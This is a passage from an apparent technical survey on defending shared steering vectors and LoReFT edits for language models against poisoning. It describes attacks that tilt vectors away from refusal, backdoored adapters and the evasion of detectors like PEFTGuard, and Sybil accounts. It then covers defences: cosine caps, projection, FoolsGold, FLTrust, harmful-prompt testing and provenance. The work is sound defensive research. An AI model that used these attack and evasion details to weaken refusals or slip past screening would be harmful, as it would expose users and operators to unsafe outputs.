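Shejwalkar and colleagues consider large attacks impractical partly because coordinating so many devices would be expensive and easy to detect. The *XFED* experiments by Mouri and colleagues suggest that attackers don't need to coordinate, but they would still have to infect the devices. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could spread widely enough, which is possible but doesn't show that infecting a fifth of a billion phones is a realistic threat.

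A more important limitation is that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy, not backdoors or attacks on particular kinds of input. A steering attacker would usually want the model to answer harmful requests but otherwise keep working well, so small losses of accuracy are weak evidence that the model would still refuse those requests. Wang and colleagues' backdoors needed only 0.5 to 1% of participants and left ordinary performance largely intact.

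If a small project has 50 people contributing to a steering vector, one attacker is 2% of the total, 200 times the smallest share in the table. In an open project, that attacker may need only an account rather than a compromised phone, and could try to register several accounts (a Sybil attack).

Shejwalkar and colleagues separately considered federated systems with up to about 100 participants, such as banks or hospitals. They found that poisoned data had no effect on these systems, even with plain averaging, and argued that malicious updates were unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. The same argument could reasonably apply to a group of hospitals sharing steering vectors, but not to a public site with anonymous uploads.

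One attacker in 50 may do little harm if everyone else wants the same behaviour, but has more influence on the direction of the average if the others want different behaviours. Suppose 49 people submit the same harmless vector of length one, at right angles to the attacker's anti-refusal vector, which the operator clips to the same length. The average then has a cosine of only 0.02 with the anti-refusal direction, well within the range that Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured for clean vectors. If the 49 instead submit vectors for 49 different behaviours, all at right angles to one another and to the attacker's, the cosine rises about sevenfold to 0.14, which is outside that range.

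## Screening contributions before and after they are applied

Robust averaging can fail when honest contributors disagree, and it doesn't help when people download a single vector. An operator can also examine each contribution, then reject or repair it. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the submitted files, because others require running the steered model thousands of times.

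### Reading the example texts

If contributors submit contrastive pairs, the operator can read them or have a language model read them. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that was harmful, resembled a jailbreak or showed signs of tampering. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control set and none of 128 harmless prompts or 320 clean pair texts, but it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts.

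Even those 17 flags were mostly accidents of wording. Eleven came from versions of one prompt, which asked the model to explain to a 10-year-old how a refrigerator works. The attack had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender", which made an odd sentence involving a child. The tilt towards anti-refusal builds up over all 40 texts, so a reader can't find it in any one of them.

The 960 texts made up 24 poisoned sets of 40 texts each. An operator who rejected every set containing a flagged text would catch more than 2% of the sets, but at most 17 of the 24. Attackers could also run the audit themselves and replace any text it flags.

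Reading the contributed examples is more useful against carelessness than against deliberate poisoning. A reader can spot random text, swapped labels and examples of the wrong behaviour, which are the kinds of corruption Anderson and colleagues studied. If a contributor sends only a finished vector, there are no examples to read.

### Measuring length and angle

An operator who has the vector can compute its length and its cosine with known harmful directions in a fraction of a second. A length limit stops enormous vectors but would have missed most of the poisoned ones. A limit of about 0.15 on the cosine with the anti-refusal direction would have worked better, separating the clean vectors, at 0.10 or less, from the poisoned ones, which averaged at least 0.22.

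An attacker who knows the limit can try to stay below it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this for lowercase on Llama-3.1-8B, where their attack had worked best. They repeated the attack with the cosine capped at five levels from 0.05 to 0.30.

| Vector | Cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 4.3% |
| Poisoned, no cap | 0.48 | 55% |
| Poisoned, cap of 0.10 | 0.10 or less | 5.7% |
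| Poisoned, cap of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3% |

With a cap of 0.10, the attacker regained only 3% of the original rise in attack success. No cap let the attacker regain more than 9%.

This result favours the defence, but it covers only one of the eight combinations of model and attribute. Under the loosest cap, the search stopped at a cosine of 0.21, although the uncapped attack had reached 0.48, so a better search might do more damage within the same cap. The other combinations may also be more vulnerable to attack. In one, a poisoned vector with an average cosine of 0.22 raised attack success by at least 19 percentage points, compared with 4 points for lowercase at 0.21.

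Steering strength may explain part of that difference, because lowercase on Llama used a strength of 2 and the other seven combinations used 3 or 4. If $\hat r$ is the anti-refusal direction with length one, the vector pushes each activation along it by

$$\alpha\,(v \cdot \hat r) = \alpha\,\lVert v\rVert \cos(v, \hat r).$$

An operator should therefore limit this whole product, not just the cosine.

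The right limit also depends on the model, because a limit that is safe for one could be far too loose for another. Li and colleagues tested a jailbreak template that makes the model begin its answer with a fixed sentence. For each unit of strength, tilting a vector a further 0.1 away from refusal went with a rise in attack success of about 4 points in Llama-2-7B and 19 points in Qwen2.5-32B.

A LoReFT intervention has no single vector to measure, but its formula allows a similar check. The intervention moves an activation along $\hat r$ by

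$$\hat r^{\top}\bigl(\Phi(h) - h\bigr) = (R\hat r)^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

If $R\hat r$ is zero, the intervention can't move any activation along $\hat r$ at that layer, whatever the input, even if it contains a trigger the operator has never seen. In the toy model, an intervention with R = (1, 0) passes because it can change only the bullet-point number. One with R = (0, 1) fails because it can change the refusal number. In practice $R\hat r$ will rarely be exactly zero, so the operator must either accept a small value or remove it.

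### Projecting harmful directions out

An operator can repair a tilted vector by subtracting its component along the harmful direction:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

In the toy model, this turns the harmful bullet-point vector (3, −2) back into (3, 0).

When Aidakhmetov and colleagues did this to their poisoned vectors, attack success fell by 9 to 51 percentage points. On average, this removed 82% of the increase that poisoning had caused, and in three of the eight combinations attack success returned to the clean vector's level or below. The share of answers with the advertised attribute changed by at most 9 points. Clean vectors hardly changed, except for the lowercase vector on Gemma, which barely worked to begin with. An operator could therefore project every submission without first deciding which are suspicious.

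Projection works much less well on vectors that weaken refusal by accident, as Li and colleagues' trait vectors showed.

Cosine limits and projection protect only the directions the operator has listed. The tested attack targeted the refusal direction, and the defence removed that same direction. A malicious vector that adds a political slant, or weakens refusal in some other way, might pass both checks. The operator can list more directions, but someone has to discover each one first, and removing it can also damage legitimate contributions. Projecting out refusal, for example, would ruin a vector meant to make the model more cautious.

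The experiments also tested only one vector at a time. A cosine limit on each vector doesn't limit the tilt of their sum, because small tilts in the same direction add up. Projection handles this better. If no vector has a component along $\hat r$, their sum has none either:

$$\sum_i \bigl(v_i - (v_i\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r\bigr) = \sum_i v_i - \Bigl(\sum_i v_i\cdot\hat r\Bigr)\hat r.$$

This protects one known direction at one layer, no matter how many vectors the operator adds. It doesn't stop vectors from adding up along an unlisted direction, or prevent damage that arises when later layers process several edits together.

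### Comparing contributions with one another

An operator with no list of harmful directions can look for suspicious patterns among the contributions. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed FoolsGold, a defence against one attacker posing as many clients. They assumed that the fake clients, which share a goal, would resemble one another more than honest clients do.

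Their example used ten honest clients, each with images of a different handwritten digit. Two fake clients, both with images of 1s labelled as 7s, were enough to make the final model read 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over all rounds and finds $m_i$, the client's highest cosine similarity with any other client. It subtracts this from 1, divides by the largest result among all clients to get $a_i$, and computes the weight

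$$w_i = \ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + \tfrac12,$$

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. A further adjustment protects honest clients who happen to resemble the fake ones. In the tests, FoolsGold held up even when 990 fake clients joined the ten honest ones. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplices to resemble, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Krum.

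With steering vectors, FoolsGold could penalize honest contributors instead of an attacker. Suppose three honest contributors supply Spanish vectors with cosines of 0.9 to one another, and an attacker supplies a vector at right angles to all three. For each honest vector, $a_i$ is 0.1 and the formula gives −1.7, so its weight is 0. The attacker's weight is 1, so the combined vector is the attacker's vector.

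When at least one contribution resembles no other, this formula starts reducing a vector's weight at a similarity of about 0.38 and reduces it to zero at 0.62. The *AutoLexSteer* vectors, with similarities of 0.3 to 0.4, would keep almost all their weight, but vectors from hundreds of people writing similar examples for a popular behaviour might lose more. Treating high similarity as a reason to investigate the accounts would be safer than penalising it automatically.

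Fake clients can also disguise themselves by adding noise that cancels out when the server combines their updates. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parts of the model that most affect its output. They concede that an attacker who knows how the defence works and controls enough accounts can still evade it. At one setting, however, this took at least ten fake clients for each honest client with opposing data.

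*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises FoolsGold for scaling badly, because it compares every pair of clients and stores all their models. This is hardly a problem for steering vectors. Ten thousand vectors of 4,096 numbers fit in about 160 megabytes, and a graphics card can compute the cosine similarity of all 50 million pairs in seconds.

Other federated defences sort updates into clusters, and Zhang and colleagues describe how these defences can fail. Some methods always make two clusters and keep the larger one, so they fail when attackers are in the majority and discard honest updates when there are no attackers. More flexible methods look for dense groups, but honest updates may be scattered while coordinated malicious ones are close together.

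Steering vectors would mostly cluster by behaviour, with vectors for Spanish in one cluster and vectors for bullet points in another. Clustering could help an operator find mislabelled vectors, but it would do little to catch a poisoned Spanish vector, which would probably still be in the Spanish cluster.

### Comparing contributions with a trusted reference

Instead of comparing contributors with one another, the operator can compare them with something known to be clean. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, had the server collect a small clean dataset of about 100 examples. In each round, the server computes its own update $g_0$ from this data and gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score,

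$$t_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\bigr).$$

It then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

FLTrust ignores client updates that are at right angles to the server's update or point against it. On a handwritten-digit task, the model's error rate stayed at 4% even when 60% of the clients colluded in an attack designed to beat FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. The accompanying proof allows any number of malicious clients but assumes that the server's and clients' examples come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the defence tolerated moderate differences between the two distributions.

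For a steering vector, the operator would compute the trusted reference from their own contrastive pairs for the same behaviour, model and layer. Twenty pairs might be enough, since the poisoning experiments used that many. However, a poisoned vector can still be close to the reference. Suppose the reference is at right angles to the anti-refusal direction, and a poisoned vector has a cosine of 0.59 with that direction while the rest of it points along the reference. Its trust score is $\sqrt{1-0.59^2}$, or 0.81. An unpoisoned vector built from different examples, with a cosine of 0.35 to the reference, would get less than half as much weight.

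The reference may be more useful for isolating what the contributed vector $v$ adds. If $u$ is the unit-length reference direction, the operator can compute $w = v - (v\cdot u)\,u$ and steer the model with $w$ alone. If $w$ makes the model answer many more harmful requests than a random vector of the same length does, the contribution needs a closer look. Nobody appears to have tested this on contributed vectors.

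### Testing behaviour on harmful prompts

The most direct check is to steer the model, send it harmful requests and count how many it answers. This can reveal a loss of refusal even when the operator doesn't know which direction caused it. If a contribution makes the model answer a share $p$ of harmful requests, the chance that a test of $n$ randomly chosen requests finds at least one harmful answer is

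$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the model answer at least one harmful request, the operator needs to test 14 requests when $p$ is 20%, the lowest attack success rate among the poisoned vectors. The operator needs 64 requests at 4.6%, the average for random directions on Llama-3.1-8B, and 299 at 1%. The requests should cover many kinds of harm, because a vector may weaken refusal for fraud but not for malware. The operator should also test the unsteered model, since it may answer some of the same requests.

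The test should also include jailbreak templates. For Li and colleagues' vectors on Qwen2.5-14B, the average effect on plain requests was about a sixth of the average effect with the template that dictates how the answer begins.

The operator still needs ordinary prompts to check that the vector has the effect its label describes and doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose the operator tests 10,000 contributions at three strengths, using 100 plain harmful requests, 100 harmful requests in a template and 100 ordinary prompts. The model has to write nine million answers, and another model has to judge them. That is expensive but feasible. Testing every pair of contributions would take billions of answers.

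Passing these tests shows little about a backdoor, because the testers are unlikely to type its trigger by chance.

### Detecting hidden triggers

No published detector appears to target backdoors in steering interventions, but several target backdoored adapters. These detectors are relevant to LoReFT interventions, which, like adapters, are small trained matrices that can respond differently to different inputs.

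Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell from an adapter's weights alone whether it was backdoored. The classifier was 98 to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack it was trained on. A classifier trained on only one attack was usually little better than guessing on others. Training on three attacks and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on a fourth attack to between 90 and 95%.

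The classifier also failed on some unfamiliar adapters. After training on standard LoRA adapters, it was only 50% accurate on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the adapter's rank during training. A base model with different dimensions needs a new classifier.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a simpler method that summarises each adapter in 20 numbers, most of which describe how large its changes are and how concentrated they are in a few directions. Their detectors made no mistakes on three models, but the test adapters had the same two types of trigger as the training adapters. Each detector was also tested on only 50 clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean adapters would still have a 36% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size.

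*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared checking an adapter's weights with testing its behaviour. The adapters were supposed to detect malicious prompts, but a trigger phrase made the backdoored ones label such prompts as harmless. The behavioural detector put various phrases before malicious prompts and checked whether any changed the label.

The table compares these detectors. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

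| Detector | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard, trained on one attack | 98–100% accuracy | 50–64% accuracy in 11 of 12 tests on new attacks, 95% in the other |
| PEFTGuard, trained on three attacks | 93–100% accuracy | 90–95% accuracy on a fourth attack |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 20 numbers | 100% accuracy | No new trigger types in the main test |
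| Lelle's weight check | AUC of 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | AUC of 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Lelle's behavioural check | AUC of 1.00 when the test phrases share words with the trigger | 83–87% caught, with no false alarms, when they don't |

The behavioural check is the more promising of Lelle's two methods because it worked on the larger model without adjustment. But one of the check's two measures failed completely on a different trigger, and the main comparison used only 34 adapters, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. *Z-PEFT* (2026) argues that realistic tests should include unfamiliar attacks, models and adapter types, because an operator doesn't know in advance which specialised detector a submission needs.

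Attackers can also adjust an adapter's weights to fool a detector. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who had trained their own copy of PEFTGuard. In one test, every altered adapter passed as clean, ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, and the backdoor still worked 46% of the time on average. Their conclusion that evading PEFTGuard badly damages the adapter is more reassuring than these results. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a later attack called CBA can make PEFTGuard ineffective by blending the backdoor into the adapter's other weights.

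Operators can't apply these detectors directly to steering, because a fixed vector has no trigger of its own and lacks the matrix structure these detectors measure. A detector for LoReFT would need a large collection of clean and backdoored interventions, and nobody appears to have published one.

### Monitoring the steered model

A backdoor that passes every test still has to activate when someone uses its trigger, so the operator can watch for it then. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters. Before deployment, it selects about 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model. While the model runs, it measures activations inside the adapter at those places and rejects any input that causes an unusually concentrated spike. Watching only these places worked much better than watching every connection. The paper acknowledges that attackers might evade the check by training backdoors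 that produce smoother activations.

LoReFT has a similar signal, the term $Wh + b - Rh$, which determines how far the intervention moves each activation. The operator could record the term's usual size on ordinary text and block answers when it is much larger. For the malicious LoReFT edit in the toy model, the term is 0 on the cooking question and −6 on the weapon request. In real interventions, the term varies more on ordinary text, so the difference would be less obvious.

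To detect harmful steering, the operator can run a sample of real requests with and without it and look for ones that only the unsteered model refuses. The size of the addition doesn't help identify harmful answers, because a fixed vector adds the same amount every time. Checking 1% of requests at random would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful answers. Checking only requests that a separate filter marks as potentially harmful would be more efficient. Either way, some users may receive harmful answers before the operator notices, unless the system holds back each answer until the check finishes.

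### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when malicious contributions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 contributions are malicious, and a check catches 95% of malicious ones but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It flags 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 malicious contributions on average and 0.02 × 9,990, or about 200, honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

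$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 199.8} \approx 4.5\%.$$

If each person had submitted one contribution, an operator who banned everyone with a flagged contribution would ban about 21 honest people for every attacker. The result would be even worse at the 93% accuracy PEFTGuard had on one unseen attack. If its errors fell equally on clean and bad adapters, it would flag about 700 honest contributions.

Combining checks can raise or lower the number of honest contributions rejected. Suppose the checks' errors are independent. If the operator rejects every contribution that fails at least one of six such checks, about 1,140 honest contributions are rejected. If the operator instead runs a second check only on contributions that the first one flags, about four honest contributions fail both, as do nine of the ten malicious ones. Errors in real checks are less independent. For example, an honest vector that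 reduces needless refusals could fail both a cosine limit and a test with harmful requests.

A smaller share of alarms are false if the operator screens for harmful contributions, whatever the contributor's intent. A vector that repeatedly makes the model answer harmful requests is unsafe even if its contributor meant well, so rejecting it is correct. If 300 of the 10,000 contributions are harmful by accident or design, the same check flags 285 of them and 194 safe ones, so most of its alarms are correct. The operator can then reject or repair a flagged contribution without accusing its contributor of bad intent.

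## Provenance, identity and the removal of contributions

By screening a contribution, an operator can learn something about what it does, but not where it came from. An operator who finds a harmful vector will want to know what else the same person submitted, which other vectors were built from the same examples, and how to remove them all. This requires provenance, a verifiable record of who made each contribution, what they made it from, and how. It also requires some way to stop one person from posing as many, because most methods of robust averaging assume that different accounts belong to different people.

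### Four claims about a contribution

A provenance record might support four claims: that the file is unaltered, that a particular account published it, that a particular method produced it from particular examples, and that it is safe. Tools exist for every claim except safety. They include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about data is true without revealing the data.

| Claim | Tools that support it | What they leave open |
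|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | Hash | Whether the original was harmful |
| This account published it | Digital signature | Who controls the account, and how many others they control |
| It came from these examples by this method | Build record, checked by repeating the computation; zero-knowledge proof of some property, such as a maximum length | Whether the examples are harmful |
| It is safe | None | |

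A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a vector's 4,096 numbers changes the hash, so anyone who knows the correct hash can check a download. The publisher can also sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Sigstore, an open-source signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes, works this way and adds a public log.

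A steering contribution may consist of several files, including the vector, the example texts and the recommended settings. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing such a bundle. A single signature covers a list of all the files and their hashes. As of June 2025, fields for the sources of training data were only planned.

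NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, as an adopter. However, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers on open sites often sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely the whole release. If a steering contributor signed only the vector, someone else could raise the recommended strength or reverse a gate's condition without invalidating the signature. Nobody appears to have measured how many shared steering vectors are signed.

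A build record lists what went into a file and the steps used to make it. Sharif has proposed a chain of signed statements running from a model's training data to its outputs, but the proposal is an individual's draft and not a standard.

Existing records often omit details needed to reproduce a model file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 repositories of popular quantized models, compressed copies that people run on their own computers. None recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them, but none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven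 of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

Repeating the computation should be easier for a steering vector. Twenty contrastive pairs need only 40 passes through the model, and the record has to specify little more than the model version, the texts, the layer, the token position and the software. Different hardware may still round numbers differently, so the operator needs a tolerance. Suppose the operator gets $v'$ and accepts the submitted vector $v$ if

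$$\lVert v - v'\rVert \le \tau\,\lVert v'\rVert.$$

If $v'$ is at right angles to the anti-refusal direction, the cosine of $v$ with that direction can be at most $\tau$. A tolerance of 1% therefore limits the cosine to 0.01, far below the 0.22 of the least tilted poisoned vector. The operator could also discard $v$ and apply $v'$. A LoReFT intervention is harder to reproduce because its training usually uses random starting values and a random example order, which the contributor would also have to record.

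### A harmful bundle with a valid certificate

In the attack that Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested, the attacker publishes a bundle containing example texts, a vector, a recommended strength and a certificate that the vector was computed from those texts. The certificate is true, so a user who repeats the computation gets the same vector. The harm comes from small wording changes in the texts. If the attacker also signs the bundle, the hashes match and the signature is valid, so the bundle passes every check in the table.

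Liu and Tsai describe the same limit for quantized models. If someone tampers with a compressed copy and signs it, the signature is valid, but repeating the compression can expose the tampering. Repeating it doesn't reveal a problem if the original weights were malicious and the publisher compressed them honestly, because it reproduces the malicious model exactly.

Requiring reproducible examples doesn't make the attack computationally demanding either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' searches for poisoned wording each took about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

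### Contributions built on other contributions

An honest contributor may start from material that someone else made. If 25 people compute different vectors from one popular set of example texts, the vectors can all inherit the same small bias against refusal, which builds up when the operator adds them together. All 25 signatures would be genuine, but the operator could not tell from them that the vectors had a common source.

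A vector may also depend on an adapter. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoored adapter once and merged it with several useful adapters without further training. The merged adapters kept the backdoor and the useful skills, and those skills give people a reason to download them. Someone could compute a harmless steering vector on a model with such an adapter and tell users to load both.

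Contributors who steer with labelled features depend on a sparse autoencoder. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a tampered autoencoder could change the output of three otherwise unchanged models.

A build record should therefore give the hash of everything the contributor started from, including the model, any adapter or autoencoder, and each example text. If one of these turns out to be harmful, the operator can find every contribution that lists it. If a contributor leaves out an adapter that affected the vector, the contribution will probably fail the reproduction check. A search by hash will find exact copies of a harmful text but miss reworded ones, because their hashes differ.

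### One attacker with 41 accounts

Suppose 40 honest people each submit one vector with no component along the anti-refusal direction, and one attacker carries out a Sybil attack, using 41 accounts to submit identical vectors with a component of 1. The median of the 81 components is then 1. The geometric median is also the attacker's vector, because more than half of the submitted vectors are identical to it.

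A better majority rule can't fix this, because 41 honest people who agreed could have sent the same vectors. An attacker may need fewer accounts if honest people want different things. If 40 honest people each have a different aim, two matching vectors from an attacker form the largest group.

Extra accounts also help an attacker in a catalogue, which does not average contributions. If screening catches 95% of malicious submissions and its errors are independent, an attacker who submits 41 different ones has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

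In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested Sybil attacks on ten simulated hospitals that trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. The fake hospitals trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. The table shows the model's AUC, which here is the chance that it gives a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived.

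| Defence | 5 false hospitals (33%) | 10 false hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold did well because the false hospitals resembled one another. In another test, five false hospitals sent random vectors, each with its own added noise, and looked less alike than the honest hospitals. FoolsGold eventually gave all the weight to the false hospitals, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

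The identity check worked regardless of what the false hospitals sent, because it admitted only hospitals with a credential from a trusted issuer, such as a licensing board. But it couldn't stop a real hospital from misbehaving. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average AUC fell to 0.411 with plain averaging, although results varied widely between runs. Adding the coordinate-wise median raised it to 0.893. An operator who averages contributions therefore has good reason to use both, because the identity check stops an attacker from creating a false majority and the median limits the damage from a dishonest minority.

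### What false accounts cost

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that large systems can't reliably prevent Sybil attacks without some central authority to verify identities. One alternative is to make every account prove it has some resource, such as computing power. Douceur showed that an attacker with 41 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can support 41 accounts. If the system checks accounts at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for any number of accounts.

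Text-message verification costs attackers very little. A code sent to a US phone number sold for an average of $0.26 in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). Verifying 41 accounts at that price would cost about $11. It would cost about $202 at the Japanese price of $4.93, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and rules on photo identification. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. Even if an attacker paid for every attempt and only 21% succeeded, verifying 41 accounts at the US price would cost about $50.

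A deposit of $20 would raise the cost to $820 if the operator held all the deposits at once. If the operator returned each deposit after a week, an attacker could open 41 accounts over 41 weeks with the same $20, which is Douceur's point about reuse. The operator also needs careful rules about who loses their deposit. Keeping the deposit whenever a contribution raised an alarm would mostly punish honest people when malicious contributions are rare.

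Attackers need time rather than money to build a reputation. Tertulino and colleagues note that honest newcomers start with none, while a patient attacker can build one up before attacking. Letting established members vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If a new account needs three vouchers, an attacker with three accepted accounts can admit as many more as they like. Douceur proved the general form of this result.

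| Barrier | What 41 false accounts require | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | About $11 at US prices, $202 at Japanese prices | People without a suitable phone number |
| $20 deposit | $820, returned if nobody discovers the attack | People who can't spare $20 or make the payment |
| Reputation | Months of good behaviour on many accounts | Newcomers and people who contribute once |
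| Credential from a trusted issuer | Deceiving or bribing the issuer, or stealing credentials | People with no recognised institution or documents, or who need to stay anonymous |

The right barrier depends on the project. A group of hospitals can easily require credentials, because public authorities already license its members. The same rule would exclude many of the hobbyists who publish control vectors under user names. A public catalogue could let them upload anonymously but include only vectors from verified people in an average.

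Recording identities on a blockchain is optional. Tertulino and colleagues did so, and estimated that it would cost about $28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, or $0.14 on a network built on top of it. Their system still relies on an honest issuer and on an operator who combines only the updates that the registry admitted.

### When privacy hides the contributions

Federated learning often uses secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the total of everyone's updates without seeing any one of them. In a common version, every pair of participants agrees on a random number called a mask. One adds it and the other subtracts it, so participant i sends

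$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji}.$$

One person in each pair adds their shared mask and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total. Suppose three people's components along the refusal direction are 0.1, 0.2 and −10. The first and second share a mask of 7, the first and third share −9, and the second and third share −4, with the first-named person in each pair adding the mask. They send −1.9, −10.8 and 3, which add up to −9.7, the correct total. The operator can see that the total is low, but the second person looks like the attacker instead of the third. Working versions use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

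Secure aggregation conflicts with most of the defences an operator might want, because it hides individual contributions. The operator can't take a median, measure one contributor's cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction, or test one vector alone. Fung and colleagues assume that nobody uses secure aggregation, because FoolsGold has to compare individual updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the same tension between privacy and filtering. The operator can still project a known harmful direction out of the total and test the combined model.

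*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) restores a little control over hidden contributions by combining secure aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs that each vector obeys a length limit. Malicious participants can then affect the total only by submitting a false vector within the limit. However, any length limit would have missed most of the poisoned steering vectors.

Comparing contributions while hiding them is harder. According to *PriRoAgg* (2024), some earlier systems reveal the distances between participants' updates, while others check each update alone and so can't use information about the group as a whole. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* suggests bucketing as a compromise, where the server sees only the averages of small groups of updates. Larger groups hide each person's update better, but they also let one attacker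 spoil a larger share of the honest contributions.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates the geometric median of participants' updates through repeated secure averages, which works because each step of the calculation is a weighted average. However, participants have to follow the procedure honestly even if their updates are bad, so the method protects better against faulty data than against a determined attacker.

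Contributors may also distrust the operator, who could quietly drop some vectors or give others extra weight. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server proves that it followed the announced rule. Participants publish commitments, which fix their updates without revealing them. The server then proves that it excluded outliers by cosine similarity and averaged the rest correctly. In the tests, the proofs took minutes to make and check, and attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average. The team chose this rule because medians and Krum require sorting and other steps that take a lot of computation to prove. The server sees every update, so it can inspect contributions, but a proof that it followed the rule doesn't show that the accepted updates were safe.

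Most steering projects can avoid the conflict by not using secure aggregation, because their contributors have already chosen to publish their vectors. Groups such as hospitals are the exception, because their examples might contain private information that a vector could leak.

### Limiting how far a contribution reaches

The safest arrangement for other users is to apply a contribution only in its author's own sessions. A poisoned vector then changes the model's answers only for the person who supplied it, if the serving software keeps users' requests separate. The public may still be at risk, because the author might want the model to answer harmful requests. An operator who hosts the model therefore still has to test whether a contribution makes it do so.

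Where people do share contributions, a cap on strength can limit the damage, since the vectors that Li and Kasneci tested did almost no harm at low strength. But a cap also weakens the advertised behaviour, and capping each vector separately doesn't limit their combined strength. If the operator allows each vector a tenth of an activation's typical length, eight vectors pointing the same way add up to 0.8 times that length, which is more than the 0.75 at which random directions weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The operator therefore also needs to cap the combined edit, which also limits what an attacker can gain from extra accounts.

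Staged release means applying a contribution to a small share of requests before applying it to all of them. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and a bad contribution makes the model answer 20% of them. Full release produces 2,000 harmful answers on the first day, while release to 1% of requests produces about 20. In either case, an operator who checks ten harmful requests to which the contribution was applied has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Staged release gives little protection against a backdoor, because an attacker can wait for full release before using the trigger.

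Leave-one-out tests help when a combination causes harm that no contribution causes alone. The operator tests the full combination, then repeats the test with each contribution removed in turn. The change in attack success when a contribution is removed estimates what it adds to this mixture. For 25 contributions and 300 prompts, this takes 26 × 300 = 7,800 answers, while an exhaustive search would require testing 33 million combinations.

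The test can miss contributions that duplicate one another. In the toy model, which refuses when the second number is above 4, a harmful request has the activation (2, 7). Two contributions each subtract 4 from the second number, taking it to −1. Removing only one leaves it at 3, so the model still answers and neither contribution appears responsible. An attacker with several accounts could deliberately submit such duplicates. Removing groups of contributions, such as everything from related accounts or everything based on the same examples, makes it easier to find the cause.

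When 100 vectors are averaged, the effect of each is also hard to measure, because one vector may change the attack success rate by less than a percentage point. A rate of 10% measured on 100 random requests has a typical sampling error of three points. Using the same requests in every test reduces this error, but the operator may still need thousands of them.

### Removing a contribution

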